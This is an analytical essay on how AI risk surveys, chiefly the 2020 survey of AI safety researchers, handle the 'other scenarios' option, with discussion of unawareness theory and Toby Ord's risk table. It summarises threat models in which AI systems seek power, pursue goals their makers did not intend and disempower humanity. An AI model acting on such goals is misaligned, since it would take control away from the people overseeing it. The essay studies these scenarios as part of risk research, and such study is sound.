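# "Other scenarios" in AI risk surveys: how much probability respondents leave for catastrophes nobody listed

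## What a leftover option is and what it might measure

Some surveys about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence give researchers a short list of ways AI could lead to disaster and ask them to divide 100% of probability among the entries. Such a list needs a catch-all option, worded "other scenarios" or "none of the above", for everything its designers left off. The probability a respondent gives to this option is called the residual. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) polled AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and found a median residual of 20%, higher than the median for any of the five listed scenarios.

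Some or all of that 20% may reflect danger that researchers expect from things nobody has thought of. But people can also put probability on "other" for ordinary reasons, and distinguishing these explanations requires a few definitions.

### What the question asks

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. For AI, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and has no realistic way of regaining it. People might stay alive and even prosperous under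 disempowerment. Public talk of "p(doom)", a person's best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, tends to blur the three. Some people who quote a figure mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

A catch-all option has to cover more when a survey defines catastrophe more widely. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* defines it very widely, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes futures in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential. A reader commented that the definition also seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe and highly capable AI would have prevented, had anyone built it in time. The survey's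 designers replied that they had meant to include such cases but could not tell whether respondents had understood the question that way. Respondents who did would have had to count that war under "other", because the war on the list was one that developments in AI had helped to cause.

A threat model, or risk scenario, describes a way AI could lead to catastrophe. Bales uses the term more strictly, for a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms, whereas an entry on a survey list may be only a sentence or two long. One well-explored threat model is power-seeking, in which highly capable AI systems acquire power and then use it to kill or disempower humanity. In Bales's own polycrisis model, disinformation, wider access to dangerous weapons, growing inequality and other harms from AI make one another worse, until together they cause a catastrophe or amount to one.

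*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that respondents to the 2020 survey gave a median estimate of about 10% for the overall chance of an AI catastrophe. In a separate question about scenarios, they had to assume that a catastrophe had happened and estimate how likely it was to have happened in each way. The probability they put on the catch-all option is therefore a share of the overall risk, and it doesn't measure how large that risk is. For example, a researcher who thinks the overall risk is 2% and another who thinks it is 50% can both put 20% on the catch-all option. For the first, this implies a 0.4% chance of a catastrophe of some unlisted kind (20% of 2%), and for the second, a 10% chance.

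### Why the list needs a leftover option

If the answers are to add to 100%, the options must between them cover every way the catastrophe could have come about, and no two of them may cover the same case. Write C for the catastrophe and T₁ to Tₙ for the listed threat models. The residual is then

P(other | C) = 1 − [P(T₁ | C) + … + P(Tₙ | C)].

No list of scenarios can cover every possible catastrophe. Without a catch-all option, a respondent who thinks the listed scenarios account for only 80% of the probability has to assign the remaining 20 points to them anyway. If she spreads those points in proportion, every listed scenario rises by a quarter, and one that she believes deserves 24% is recorded as 30%. Her answers would add up to 100%, but they would misstate what she thinks. A catch-all option solves this problem because it covers every catastrophe that the list leaves out.

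A leftover option does not stop the listed scenarios from overlapping. A war that begins with one country's deliberate misuse of AI could count as "war" or as "misuse", and careful wording can settle only some of these cases in advance. Clarke and colleagues conceded afterwards that their scenarios overlapped. Overlap can affect how much probability is left for "other" because a respondent who cannot decide between two scenarios may choose neither.

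### Unlikely, or never thought of

Someone who gives a scenario 1%, or even 0%, has considered it and judged it, whereas someone unaware of the scenario has never had it in mind and so has made no judgement about it. *Unawareness and Implicit Belief* (Elliott, 2018) illustrates unawareness with Iggy, who belongs to an isolated tribe that has met no outsiders for hundreds of years. Iggy neither believes nor doubts that the eastern grey kangaroo lives as far north as the Cape York Peninsula. It would even be odd to call Iggy undecided, because a person suspends judgement about a question after considering it, and Iggy lacks the concepts to consider this one.

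Most unawareness is less drastic. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) separates being unable to conceive of something from failing to attend to it. Its example is Inspector Gregory from the Sherlock Holmes story, who had every concept he needed to think about the dog that did nothing in the night-time but did not think about it. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson call both kinds limited awareness. They count a person as unaware of a possibility if she could not take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. This broad sense suits questionnaires, because a respondent gives no separate probability to a scenario she could imagine but doesn't think of that day, or to one she could never have imagined.

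People can know, without contradiction, that they are unaware of something they cannot name. In *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, the psychologist Smithson observes that other people can point to things we are unaware of, but that we cannot do it for ourselves, since naming the thing would mean having it in mind. We can still know that such things exist. In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, Halpern and Rêgo (2018) describe a family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist is aware of things that could help the patient and that the doctor is unaware of, but is unlikely to know what any of them are.

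Survey respondents are worse placed than the doctor, because no specialist in AI catastrophes already has the full list. They have to rely on the kind of grounds Steele and Stefánsson give for expecting surprises: the situation is new and complicated, and similar situations have surprised people before. One of Steele and Stefánsson's main examples is radical technological change. Early industrialists considering new methods of manufacturing and transport had no idea that these could change the climate.

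Grounds like these support a belief but fall short of knowledge. Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, proves from two assumptions about knowledge that a rational agent cannot know whether she knows everything. When she learns something new, she finds out that she was missing something earlier, but not whether she is missing anything now. But Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, build a theory of choice on the premise that a person who cannot know what she does not know may still believe there is something left to discover.

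Recognized unawareness is a person's belief that there are relevant possibilities they have not thought of. This belief can be strong or weak, and it can be badly wrong. A researcher may be confident that she has overlooked nothing when she has overlooked a great deal, or worry about gaps when her list is complete. So even a survey that isolated recognized unawareness perfectly would measure how much researchers believe they have missed, not how much they have actually missed.

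### What goes into a residual

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson use "subjective catch-all" for the possibilities that a person suspects she has left out but cannot specify. The catch-all on a questionnaire instead covers whatever the survey's designers left out, and a respondent may know some of those possibilities very well.

A hypothetical respondent gives 80 of her 100 points to the listed scenarios and 20 to "other scenarios". An interviewer then asks her what the 20 points were for.

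She explains that 9 of the points were for a scenario she could describe in a paragraph but that the survey didn't list. In it, governments and companies gradually hand more decisions to AI systems, no single step looks dangerous, and eventually no human institution can take the decisions back. These 9 points are the known but unlisted part of her residual.

Another 5 points, the ill-fitting part, were for catastrophes that the list only partly covers. The list had entries for misuse and war, but she can imagine misuse, war and some economic collapse making each other worse in a way that neither entry quite describes.

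She can't describe any specific scenario behind the last 6 points. She thinks people in her field have been surprised before and will be again, and she wanted to leave room for that. These points are the unforeseen part, and only they reflect recognized unawareness. The other 14 are for things she has in mind and could explain.

The boundaries between the parts are not sharp. If our respondent had read Bales on polycrisis, she might have reported her 5 points as a known scenario with its own name. That would not matter much, since she can describe the scenario either way. The boundary of the unforeseen part is more important, and it is also a matter of degree. A person may vaguely sense that the trouble will come through financial markets, for example, but be unable to say more. Steele and Stefánsson point out that propositions can be more or less abstract and that people reason with quite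 abstract ones all the time. A workable rule is to count a scenario as unforeseen when the respondent could not describe it well enough for someone else to add it to the list.

The survey's results show only our respondent's total of 20, not this breakdown. They show the same 20 for a colleague who put all 20 points on one neglected scenario and thinks the list is otherwise complete, and for another who has no unlisted scenario in mind and gave all 20 points to the unforeseen. If the list had included the slow loss of control, our respondent would have answered 11 without changing any of her beliefs.

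Some respondents in 2020 used a comment box to describe the scenarios they had in mind, which is good evidence that the leftover option partly measures known but unlisted scenarios. Comments are weaker evidence about unforeseen scenarios, because people can only write down what they are able to describe. An empty box might come from a respondent who was thinking of the unforeseen or from one who was in a hurry.

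Nuclear safety analysts have faced a similar mixture. Draft guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for what a risk assessment leaves out, including both phenomena that nobody has recognized and factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed method of handling. An engineer can, for example, study an identified factor or add a safety margin for it, but has nothing specific to study when the phenomenon is unrecognized. The 9 points and the 6 differ in the same way.

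There are three views of what a residual like our respondent's 20 points means. The first is that it is a real degree of belief in the unforeseen. People can sensibly hold a probability that the cause will be something they have not thought of, and the catch-all option captures it, though imperfectly. The second is that the residual mostly reflects how the list was drawn up. On this view, most of it consists of points like her 14, and a different list would have produced a different number from the same people. The third is that no meaningful probability can be given to the unforeseen, so her other 6 points do not express one, however sincerely she offers them. Someone could hold the second and third views together, taking most of the residual to be an effect of the list and the rest to have no meaning as a probability. The first view is wrong if either of the other two is entirely right.

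## The 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent their questionnaire to 135 researchers in August 2020, and 75 of them (56%) replied. They published a shortened account of the results, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, in June 2021. The researchers they approached either worked at organisations concerned with AI safety or policy, such as the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, or did similar research independently. Earlier surveys had polled AI experts in general, whereas this one went to people who had already made AI risk their career, as Scott Alexander pointed out in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. Such people are more likely than most to know of a catastrophe that a short list leaves out.

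Nobody on the team had experience with surveys, Clarke wrote that October in *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*. To improve the questions, the team held calls with about ten testers, who filled in drafts while thinking aloud.

### The question and the list

The scenario question was conditional on an AI catastrophe. It listed the five scenarios the designers considered most prominent in earlier discussions, followed by "other scenarios".

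| Option | What it covers | What its description sets aside |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future then contains very little of what we value | Nothing |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Training accidentally produces several AIs that seek influence. Once capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future | Nothing |
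| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future | Cases where either scenario above also occurs |
| War | A war between humans, made worse by AI, causes the catastrophe. It would not have happened without developments in AI, and deliberate human action is the immediate cause | Nothing |
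| Misuse | One or more actors intentionally misuse AI and so cause the catastrophe | Misuse in a war that would not have occurred without developments in AI |
| Other scenarios | Everything else | |

The first name comes from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the next two from an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. All three scenarios involve misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The designers later thought they had made a mistake by naming one scenario after Bostrom's book, because the book describes many scenarios.

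### The results

The five listed scenarios had medians between 10% and 12.5% and means between 15% and 18%. "Other scenarios" had a median of 20% and a mean of 25%, both above the roughly 17% that each of the six options would get in an equal split.

Respondents disagreed a lot, despite the similar medians. Nearly all of them (96%) gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% gave 10% or less to at least three. Yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. On "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, a span of 15 percentage points. Across the six options, this span varied from 15 to 31 points. Answers were on average 9 to 18 points from the mean, depending on the option. That distance would have been about 28 points if the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option.

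*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* gives no separate measure of spread for "other", but even the low end of these ranges is wide next to a median of 20%. If the middle half of the answers spanned at least 15 points, then a quarter of respondents gave "other" 12.5% or less, or a quarter gave it 27.5% or more, and quite possibly both. Many researchers would have rejected 20% as an estimate of their own view.

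Respondents also had little confidence in their answers. They rated their certainty on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 ("completely certain, like probability estimates for a fair dice"), and the median was 2. A researcher can believe that the list is complete and still have no idea how to divide probability among its entries, so this low figure is not evidence of recognized unawareness. The question also covered the answers in general, so it doesn't show how sure anyone was about "other" in particular.

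### Whether the answers add up

If every respondent had given a probability to all six options, and each person's answers had totalled 100%, the six means would also total 100%. The published figures barely allow a total of 100%. If one listed scenario had a mean of 15% and another a mean of 18%, as the reported range suggests, the six means total between 103% and 112%. Rounding could account for the excess at the lower end, but only if it had raised all six means by about half a point.

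Skipped questions are a likely reason that the total exceeds 100%. Clarke said in a comment that the survey had asked people not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. Suppose a survey lists only scenario X, scenario Y and "other", and two people respond. The first gives 50% to X, 30% to Y and 20% to "other". The second hasn't thought much about Y, so she skips it and gives 70% to X and 30% to "other". Each person's answers total 100%, but the means are 60% for X, 30% for Y (from one answer) and 25% for "other", which add up to 115%.

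The medians also suggest that some respondents skipped questions. According to *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, respondents chose their answers from lists of fixed options. For the question about overall risk, the list rose one point at a time from 1% to 10% and then five points at a time. If the scenario questions used the same list, nobody could have answered 12.5%, so a median of 12.5% must be the midpoint between a 10% and a 15%. That can happen only with an even number of answers, so at least one of the 75 respondents must have left that scenario blank.

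The answers may also not have had to total 100%. The designers do not state whether they did. They went back and forth over whether to make the scenarios mutually exclusive, because one tester would suggest a change and the next would suggest undoing it. If two scenarios can both occur, a consistent respondent can give them probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Respondents might then have judged "other" on its own, as they judged war or misuse, rather than giving it whatever probability the rest of the list left over.

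None of this changes the mean residual of 25% much. Scaling the means down to total 100% would reduce it to between 22% and 24%.

Adding medians together is more misleading. The medians for the three misaligned-AI scenarios sum to less than 40%, but the median of respondents' totals for those scenarios was 50%. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, which takes this survey as its starting point, adds the medians for war, misuse and "other" and concludes that together they held around 40% of the probability. If each respondent's answers totalled 100%, the median total for war, misuse and "other" was also 50%, because each person's total for them is whatever remains after the misaligned-AI scenarios.

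### What respondents could count as "other"

The one-hour instruction is hard to apply to a catch-all option, because nobody can have spent an hour on a scenario they have never thought of. A respondent who took the instruction literally would have filled in "other" only if she had spent an hour on a particular unlisted scenario, and would have left it blank if she only wanted to allow for surprises. If many respondents read the instruction this way, the 20% comes mostly from scenarios they knew of but the survey didn't list. But others could have counted time spent wondering what the field had missed, or decided that the instruction applied only to the five named scenarios.

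Skipped answers could also have raised the residual. Respondents who thought the list was complete may have left "other" blank instead of entering a very low figure, and the median would then exclude them. Others may have skipped a listed scenario and put its share under "other" so that their answers added up to 100%, in which case their residual would include a scenario that was on the list. The published results do not give the number of answers to each option, so only the designers can tell how large these effects were.

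The definition of an existential catastrophe due to AI caused a different problem, because it was broader than the list of scenarios. The five scenarios give fairly good coverage of catastrophes that AI causes or helps to cause. But the definition also included futures where humanity survives and wastes its potential, and only part 1 of "What failure looks like" comes close to those. Even that scenario requires AIs that pursue the wrong goals. A researcher who expected people to keep control of AI and then use it to lock in mediocre values or institutions forever could put that outcome only under "other", although the survey's definition included it.

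Daniel Filan, who had taken the survey, recalled being unsure whether to count catastrophes that a safe and capable AI would have prevented, such as a reader's example of a nuclear war in 2050. One of the designers guessed that few respondents had thought of such cases and that the results had not suffered much, but accepted Filan's comment as a sign that the ambiguity had mattered to at least one person. The guess is plausible for wars that AI might have prevented, since they are not an obvious case to consider. It is less plausible for futures in which humanity survives but wastes its potential, because the definition mentioned those. One of the designers also suspected that some people had read "existential catastrophe" as extinction alone, since respondents often ignore clarifications. Those respondents would have had fewer unlisted cases to consider. Two researchers with the same beliefs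 could therefore have given quite different probabilities for unlisted scenarios, depending on how carefully they read the instructions.

*Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* describes such errors as "silent". When a concept is vague, respondents interpret it in different ways and the survey's designers average the answers without noticing. Clarke doubted that sharper wording would have solved the problem, because for many of the concepts no way of dividing up the possibilities would have satisfied most researchers.

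The descriptions deal with overlap between scenarios only in the two places shown in the table, and several respondents complained about it. For example, they leave unclear whether a war that ends with a hostile AI in control belongs under "war" or "Superintelligence". A reader, Maxime Riche, objected in 2023 that the overlap between the scenarios about misaligned AI and the two about human conflict and misuse did not seem large. That may be right, and overlap does not always enlarge "other". Someone who counted a war ending in AI control under both headings would have raised the total and left "other" unchanged.

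### What respondents wrote under "other"

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports that most of the scenarios respondents described in the comment box had no public write-up, and that researchers had explored the rest in less detail than the five on the list. Many of these unlisted scenarios were therefore probably familiar only to the respondent who described them or to a few colleagues.

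Martin had transcripts of all the descriptions and summarises them. Some concerned the automation of critical infrastructure, which could make society fragile and set off crises across many systems at once. Others described a gradual erosion of values, institutions and human abilities, or AI systems that run things without human oversight, much as a bureaucracy does. Some described AI systems that seem aligned and optimise the goals people gave them, but cause harm nobody anticipated. In others, AI makes the world too stable, so that humanity gets stuck in a very bad state. Martin misdates the survey to 2019, but the summary is still valuable because it draws on the transcripts.

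Some of these scenarios overlap with ones on the list. An AI that optimises the goal it was given and does unexpected damage sounds a lot like part 1 of "What failure looks like". The respondent who described it under "other" presumably saw some difference, such as the kind of harm or how humans lose influence. This looks more like a scenario that fits a listed category poorly than a known scenario that the survey left out.

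The worlds that are too stable are also hard to classify. Martin created a new category, totalitarianism, for some of them. But *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* includes, among its examples of the survey's "misuse" scenario, a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent and entrench itself forever. At least one respondent seems to have put something close to this under "other" instead. The survey's one-sentence description of misuse permits either choice.

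Some of the scenarios the list left out were already familiar to researchers or soon became so. Two years after the survey, Clarke, one of its designers, set out a broader scheme in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (2022). It includes three scenarios that had no entry in the 2020 list: "value erosion", in which competition shapes the future so strongly that humanity becomes powerless without ever formally losing control to AI; a "lame" future, in which people lock in poor choices; and conflicts in which powerful AI systems threaten to create suffering digital minds. The scheme doesn't show whether respondents had these scenarios in mind in 2020.

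People may have had such scenarios in mind partly because of their jobs. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the unpublished full paper found that respondents worried slightly more about scenarios related to their own field. People in government and policy gave more probability to war and misuse, and people in technical work gave more to failures of optimisation. The differences seemed to be around 10% versus 15%. If the same tendency holds for unlisted scenarios, a researcher who specialised in one of them could record her extra worry only under the catch-all option.

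Martin reads the 20% as a sign of "significant doubts" among researchers that the five categories covered everything. That is a fair reading as long as it isn't taken to mean that they doubted anyone could complete the list.

We can't tell from the comments how much of the 20% went to scenarios that respondents could describe. The designers report only that "some" researchers left descriptions, and nobody had to attach a probability to what they wrote. Clarke later wished the survey had included more open questions. One example, which would have helped here, was to ask respondents to assume the catastrophe had happened and say what they would expect the major causes to have been, and why. A survey specialist replied that open questions take far more effort to answer, and that the people who skip them are not a random selection. The 2020 comments probably have the same bias.

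### From a share of the risk to an amount of risk

Converting the residual into an amount of risk requires an overall risk estimate from the same respondents, and this survey is unusual in including both. The mean overall estimate was 23% and the median was 10%, with individual answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%.

The simplest estimate is 20% of 10%, or a 2% chance of a catastrophe through some unlisted scenario. Using the means instead gives 25% of 23%, or just under 6%. Even 2% would be high for scenarios that mostly had no public write-up.

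But 2% is only a rough guide to what a typical respondent believed, because the person with the median overall estimate need not have the median residual. Suppose three researchers put the overall risk at 2%, 10% and 50%, and their residuals are 5%, 20% and 60% in some order. The medians are then 10% and 20%, whoever gave which residual, and multiplying them always gives 2%. The actual median depends on how the answers pair up:

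| | Overall risk | Residual (case 1) | Risk from unlisted scenarios (case 1) | Residual (case 2) | Risk from unlisted scenarios (case 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 2% | 20% | 0.4% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Researcher B | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 60% | 6% |
| Researcher C | 50% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Median | 10% | 20% | 0.5% | 20% | 6% |

Multiplying the means has a related flaw: it gives the right average only if people's residuals are uncorrelated with their overall estimates. The true average is below 6% if the most worried researchers had a specific takeover scenario in mind and left little for "other", and above 6% if they were worried because they saw many possible dangers. Only the survey's designers could calculate it, by multiplying each person's two answers before averaging, because they had promised respondents that nobody else would see the raw results.

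Another reason not to rely on the 2% is that the median residual gives every respondent equal weight, including those who thought a catastrophe very unlikely. To answer the scenario question, someone who put the risk at 0.1% had to imagine that she had been badly wrong. She might reason that, if the listed scenarios are as unlikely as she thinks, the cause was probably something else. Even a large residual from her would represent at most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from unlisted scenarios, while a researcher near 100% who left only 5% for "other" would be putting that chance at nearly 5%.

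### The designers' own conclusion

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett did not try to explain what the 20% measured. They cited it, along with the disagreement and low confidence among respondents, in concluding that researchers should explore more scenarios. They recommended analysing known scenarios in greater detail and searching systematically for new ones ("horizon scanning"). They acknowledged that progress might be hard because disagreement had persisted despite earlier attempts to resolve it, but judged that few people had tried.

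Their advice makes sense under more than one interpretation of the residual. Someone needs to write up the known scenarios that the survey didn't list, and worry about unforeseen scenarios is a reason to look for them. The advice helps less with the part of the residual that comes from scenarios fitting the listed categories poorly, which calls for a better list. *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* adds that the team had not fixed its method of analysis in advance, which Clarke considered a reason to be somewhat more sceptical of the conclusions. This matters less for the 20% figure, which is the median response.

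## The view that the residual is a real degree of belief in the unforeseen

People spend money on dangers they cannot name. An "all-risks" insurance policy covers damage to a house from any cause it does not exclude, so the insurer has to price it without a complete list of causes. Builders budget a contingency sum, and families save for emergencies they could not describe in advance. Someone who sets aside 10% of a budget for these purposes, rather than 1% or 50%, has an opinion about surprises. On the view that the residual is a real degree of belief, a researcher who keeps 6 of her 100 points for scenarios she cannot describe also has an opinion about surprises.

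However, a family may keep a large reserve either because it thinks surprises are common or because it thinks they are rare but ruinous. If the residual is a probability, there must be some way to separate how likely the unforeseen is from how bad it would be.

### Reading the probability off people's choices

Karni and Vierø show how to do this with bets. They start from a list of actions and a list of the consequences the decision maker knows about. Their example has two medications for the same complaint, an old one that doctors have used for some time and a new one just approved after doing better in tests. The known consequences are success and failure. They add a third, x, defined only as "none of the above". It stands for any side effects nobody has thought of. There may be one, many or none.

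A state of the world then specifies what each medication would do. With three possible results for each of two medications, there are nine states. Four of them contain only successes and failures, so the decision maker can describe them completely. The other five contain at least one x.

The model allows only bets that somebody could settle once the facts are known. A bet can pay x, a consequence the person has never thought of, only if something new turns up, because only then is x a definite thing that can be handed over. Karni and Vierø prove that if a person's preferences among such bets meet seven conditions, she chooses as if she had a probability for every state, a utility (a number for how good or bad something is) for every known consequence, and one further utility for x.

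Suppose a patient is sure that the old medication will have no unforeseen effects, but is less sure about the new one. She can choose between two bets, each with a prize of £100. One pays if the new medication leads to a listed result, whether success or failure. The other pays if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. She prefers the urn if 95 of the balls are red, prefers the medication bet if 75 are, and has no preference if 85 are. Her probability for a listed result is therefore 85%, which leaves 15% for unforeseen results, none of which she has had to describe.

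A further choice shows how bad she expects the unforeseen to be. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0. Suppose something unforeseen has happened, and she can either accept failure or toss a coin between success and the new side effect, whatever it is. If she is indifferent, the average of 1 and the utility of x must be 0, so x is worth −1 to her. Suppose her probabilities for the two medications are these:

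| | Success (worth 1) | Failure (worth 0) | Unforeseen (worth −1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old medication | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.70 |
| New medication | 80% | 5% | 15% | 0.65 |

She would bet that the new medication is more likely to succeed, yet she takes the old one. Karni and Vierø say an observer could take this pair of choices as a sign that someone is aware of her own unawareness. If she thought success and failure were the only possible results, she would take whichever medication was more likely to succeed. A less fearful patient might have the same probabilities, including the 15% for an unforeseen result, but think such a result no worse than failure. The new medication would then be worth 0.80 to him, and he would take it.

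The patient's 15% reflects only recognized unawareness, because the list is her own and contains every result she knows of. A survey's designers write its list, so a respondent's residual may also include scenarios that she knows of but they left out. Even the model does not always separate the two, since the same mathematics also fits a person who worries that she has forgotten to include a consequence she knows.

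The method is also hard to apply to an AI catastrophe. Nobody could collect on a bet about the cause of human extinction. People would survive to settle a bet about permanent disempowerment, but they would have to agree on what had caused it. Researchers can still say which bet they would prefer if someone could settle it. A survey that only asks for a number gives weaker evidence of belief, because a respondent who dreads the unknown may write down a higher figure than she would reveal by betting.

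The single probability also depends on the conditions Karni and Vierø chose. They describe rival models in which people prepare for surprises without assigning them a single probability. In a model by the economists Grant and Quiggin, the decision maker cannot quantify how likely a surprise is, and in one by Kochov, she has a set of probabilities. So insurance and savings show that people take the unforeseen seriously, but they do not prove that everyone assigns it a precise probability.

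### What "none of the above" can mean

A different worry is whether anyone can really have "none of the above" in mind. Steele and Stefánsson use the example of a tenant deciding whether to keep renting or buy. She considers two possibilities, that her rent will go up and that it won't. In what they call the catch-all model, she also has a third entry for any other way her landlord might affect where she lives. When it occurs to her that the landlord could sell the flat, she takes that possibility out of the catch-all and leaves the rest there. The full set of possibilities becomes more detailed but never grows, so she can keep using ordinary probabilities.

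Steele and Stefánsson treat this as a first pass and reject it as a general account. Some people never suspect that they have missed anything, so they have no third entry. The more serious problem is that a strict catch-all has to contain every possibility the person has not thought of. To understand it, she would have to grasp the complete set of possibilities and subtract the ones she knows. She has no access to that set, and the idea of such a set may not even be coherent. An outside observer could add the entry for her with a probability of zero, but this would describe what the observer knows, not how she reasons.

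The model they prefer has no leftover entry. It starts from the simple statements a person has in mind, such as "I buy" and "the rent goes up", and builds her possibilities from the combinations she thinks consistent. Her awareness can grow in two ways. Expansion adds a possibility incompatible with the ones she already had, as when she thinks of the sale. Refinement splits possibilities she already had into more detailed ones, as when she thinks of a rise in interest rates.

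For someone who suspects a gap, they add a subjective catch-all, which doesn't have to cover everything that could possibly happen. They consider this fairly ordinary. A commuter deciding whether to cycle to work can give a probability to "some unusual road incident" without working through possibilities such as collisions and swooping magpies. In another of their examples, someone planning a day at the beach gives 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud, and 0.2 to some kind of weather she hasn't thought of. A survey respondent can give a probability to "a cause I haven't thought of" in the same way.

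Such an entry can also change what people do. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a policymaker considering solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. She might favour it given any of the outcomes she can describe and still decide against it because she fears outcomes she can't describe. Her refusal reveals only the combined effect of how probable and how bad she thinks the catch-all is, and it would take bets like the patient's to separate the two.

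The difference between expansion and refinement limits what any leftover option can measure. Suppose a respondent expects that someone will misuse AI to cause a catastrophe in a way that nobody has yet imagined. She will put this under "misuse", and her residual will include only surprises that fall outside every listed scenario. The broader the scenarios are, the more of her recognized unawareness they cover. So even if the 6 points are a valid probability, they understate how much she thinks she has failed to foresee.

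### Toby Ord's separate lines for "unforeseen" and "other"

*The Precipice* (2020), Ord's book about existential risks of every kind, includes a table of his best guesses at the chance that each source of risk, including unforeseen ones, will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. Dickens (2020) reproduces the table in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*. Two of the table's lines are catch-alls for anthropogenic (human-caused) risks.

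| Source of risk | Chance in the next 100 years | Share of the sum of all lines |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 53% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 18% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 18% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 11% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Under 1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Under 1% |
| All remaining lines together | About 1 in 800 | Under 1% |

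The lines add up to 19%, a little more than Ord's overall estimate of 1 in 6, partly because a simple sum double-counts futures in which more than one of the dangers would have struck. The unforeseen line is 20% of the 1 in 6 total, and the "other" line is 12%.

Ord's "other" line covers dangers he could describe but did not list separately. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) lists the five he included: dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. This line corresponds to the known but unlisted part of a survey residual, and Ord's "unforeseen" line corresponds to the unforeseen part. If the table had combined the two lines, it would have shown about 1 in 19, and readers could not have told that five-eighths of that was for things Ord could not name.

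This makes the 1 in 30 a much better measure of recognized unawareness than the 20% in the 2020 survey. Another reason is that Ord wrote the list as well as the estimates, so he didn't have to put a risk he knew about under "unforeseen" because somebody else had left it out.

We can learn little about unforeseen AI catastrophes from the figure, however. Most of them would presumably come under "unaligned AI", and Aird points out that the boundaries of that category are unclear. It might cover only AI systems that seize control, or it might also include systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner or that upset nuclear deterrence. A surprise in any of these areas could fall within an existing category, as one arguably has. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that the leading work in AI had moved from game-playing agents to language models, and that the takeover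 scenario the book had concentrated on no longer applied directly. This greatly changes how an AI catastrophe might happen but does not affect the number for unforeseen risks.

The talk covered climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear weapons had risen, and the other two had no clear direction. He thought none of the four numbers had changed much. He did not revisit either catch-all estimate.

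In the podcast interview *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord called the figures his own subjective estimates, meant to show the order of magnitude, and said he did not expect the book's arguments to compel anyone to accept them. He argues for taking unforeseen risks seriously by saying that if the scientists of 1930 had listed the existential risks of the next hundred years, they would have missed most of those in his book. According to Dickens, Ord went no higher than 1 in 30 mainly because humanity will probably be working harder against such risks by the time new ones arrive.

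Aird found both figures surprisingly high next to the rest of the table. They imply that unforeseen risks are about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, and the five "other" risks together 20 times as dangerous. But Aird had not thought much about these risks and did not argue for different numbers. Aird also doubted Ord's statement that each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 3, because that margin seemed too narrow for this subject.

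The only other estimate Dickens could find suggests that Aird was right about the margin. In a 2015 report, Pamlin and Armstrong gave "unknown consequences" a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, about a thirty-third of Ord's figure. Dickens thinks that is much too low, though Pamlin and Armstrong's estimates for other risks are also mostly far below Ord's. Both sources still rank the unforeseen among the largest risks. Pamlin and Armstrong put it above every other risk they quantified, except possibly AI, while Ord put it level with engineered pandemics and below AI.

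### Whether there is evidence behind the number

One objection to a gap that wide is that people can report a number without any evidence for it. The bets don't rule this out. If the patient had been indifferent at 99 red balls instead of 85, her choices could have been just as consistent, and her probability for the unforeseen would have been 1%. Consistent choices show that she has a degree of belief, but not that it is reasonable.

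The best reply is that past surprises are evidence about future ones, even if nobody can name the next one. An insurer can price an all-risks policy from earlier claims, including claims for causes that nobody expected. Similarly, Steele and Stefánsson's policymaker may judge the catch-all to be bad because the unforeseen effects of major technologies have tended to disrupt nature and society.

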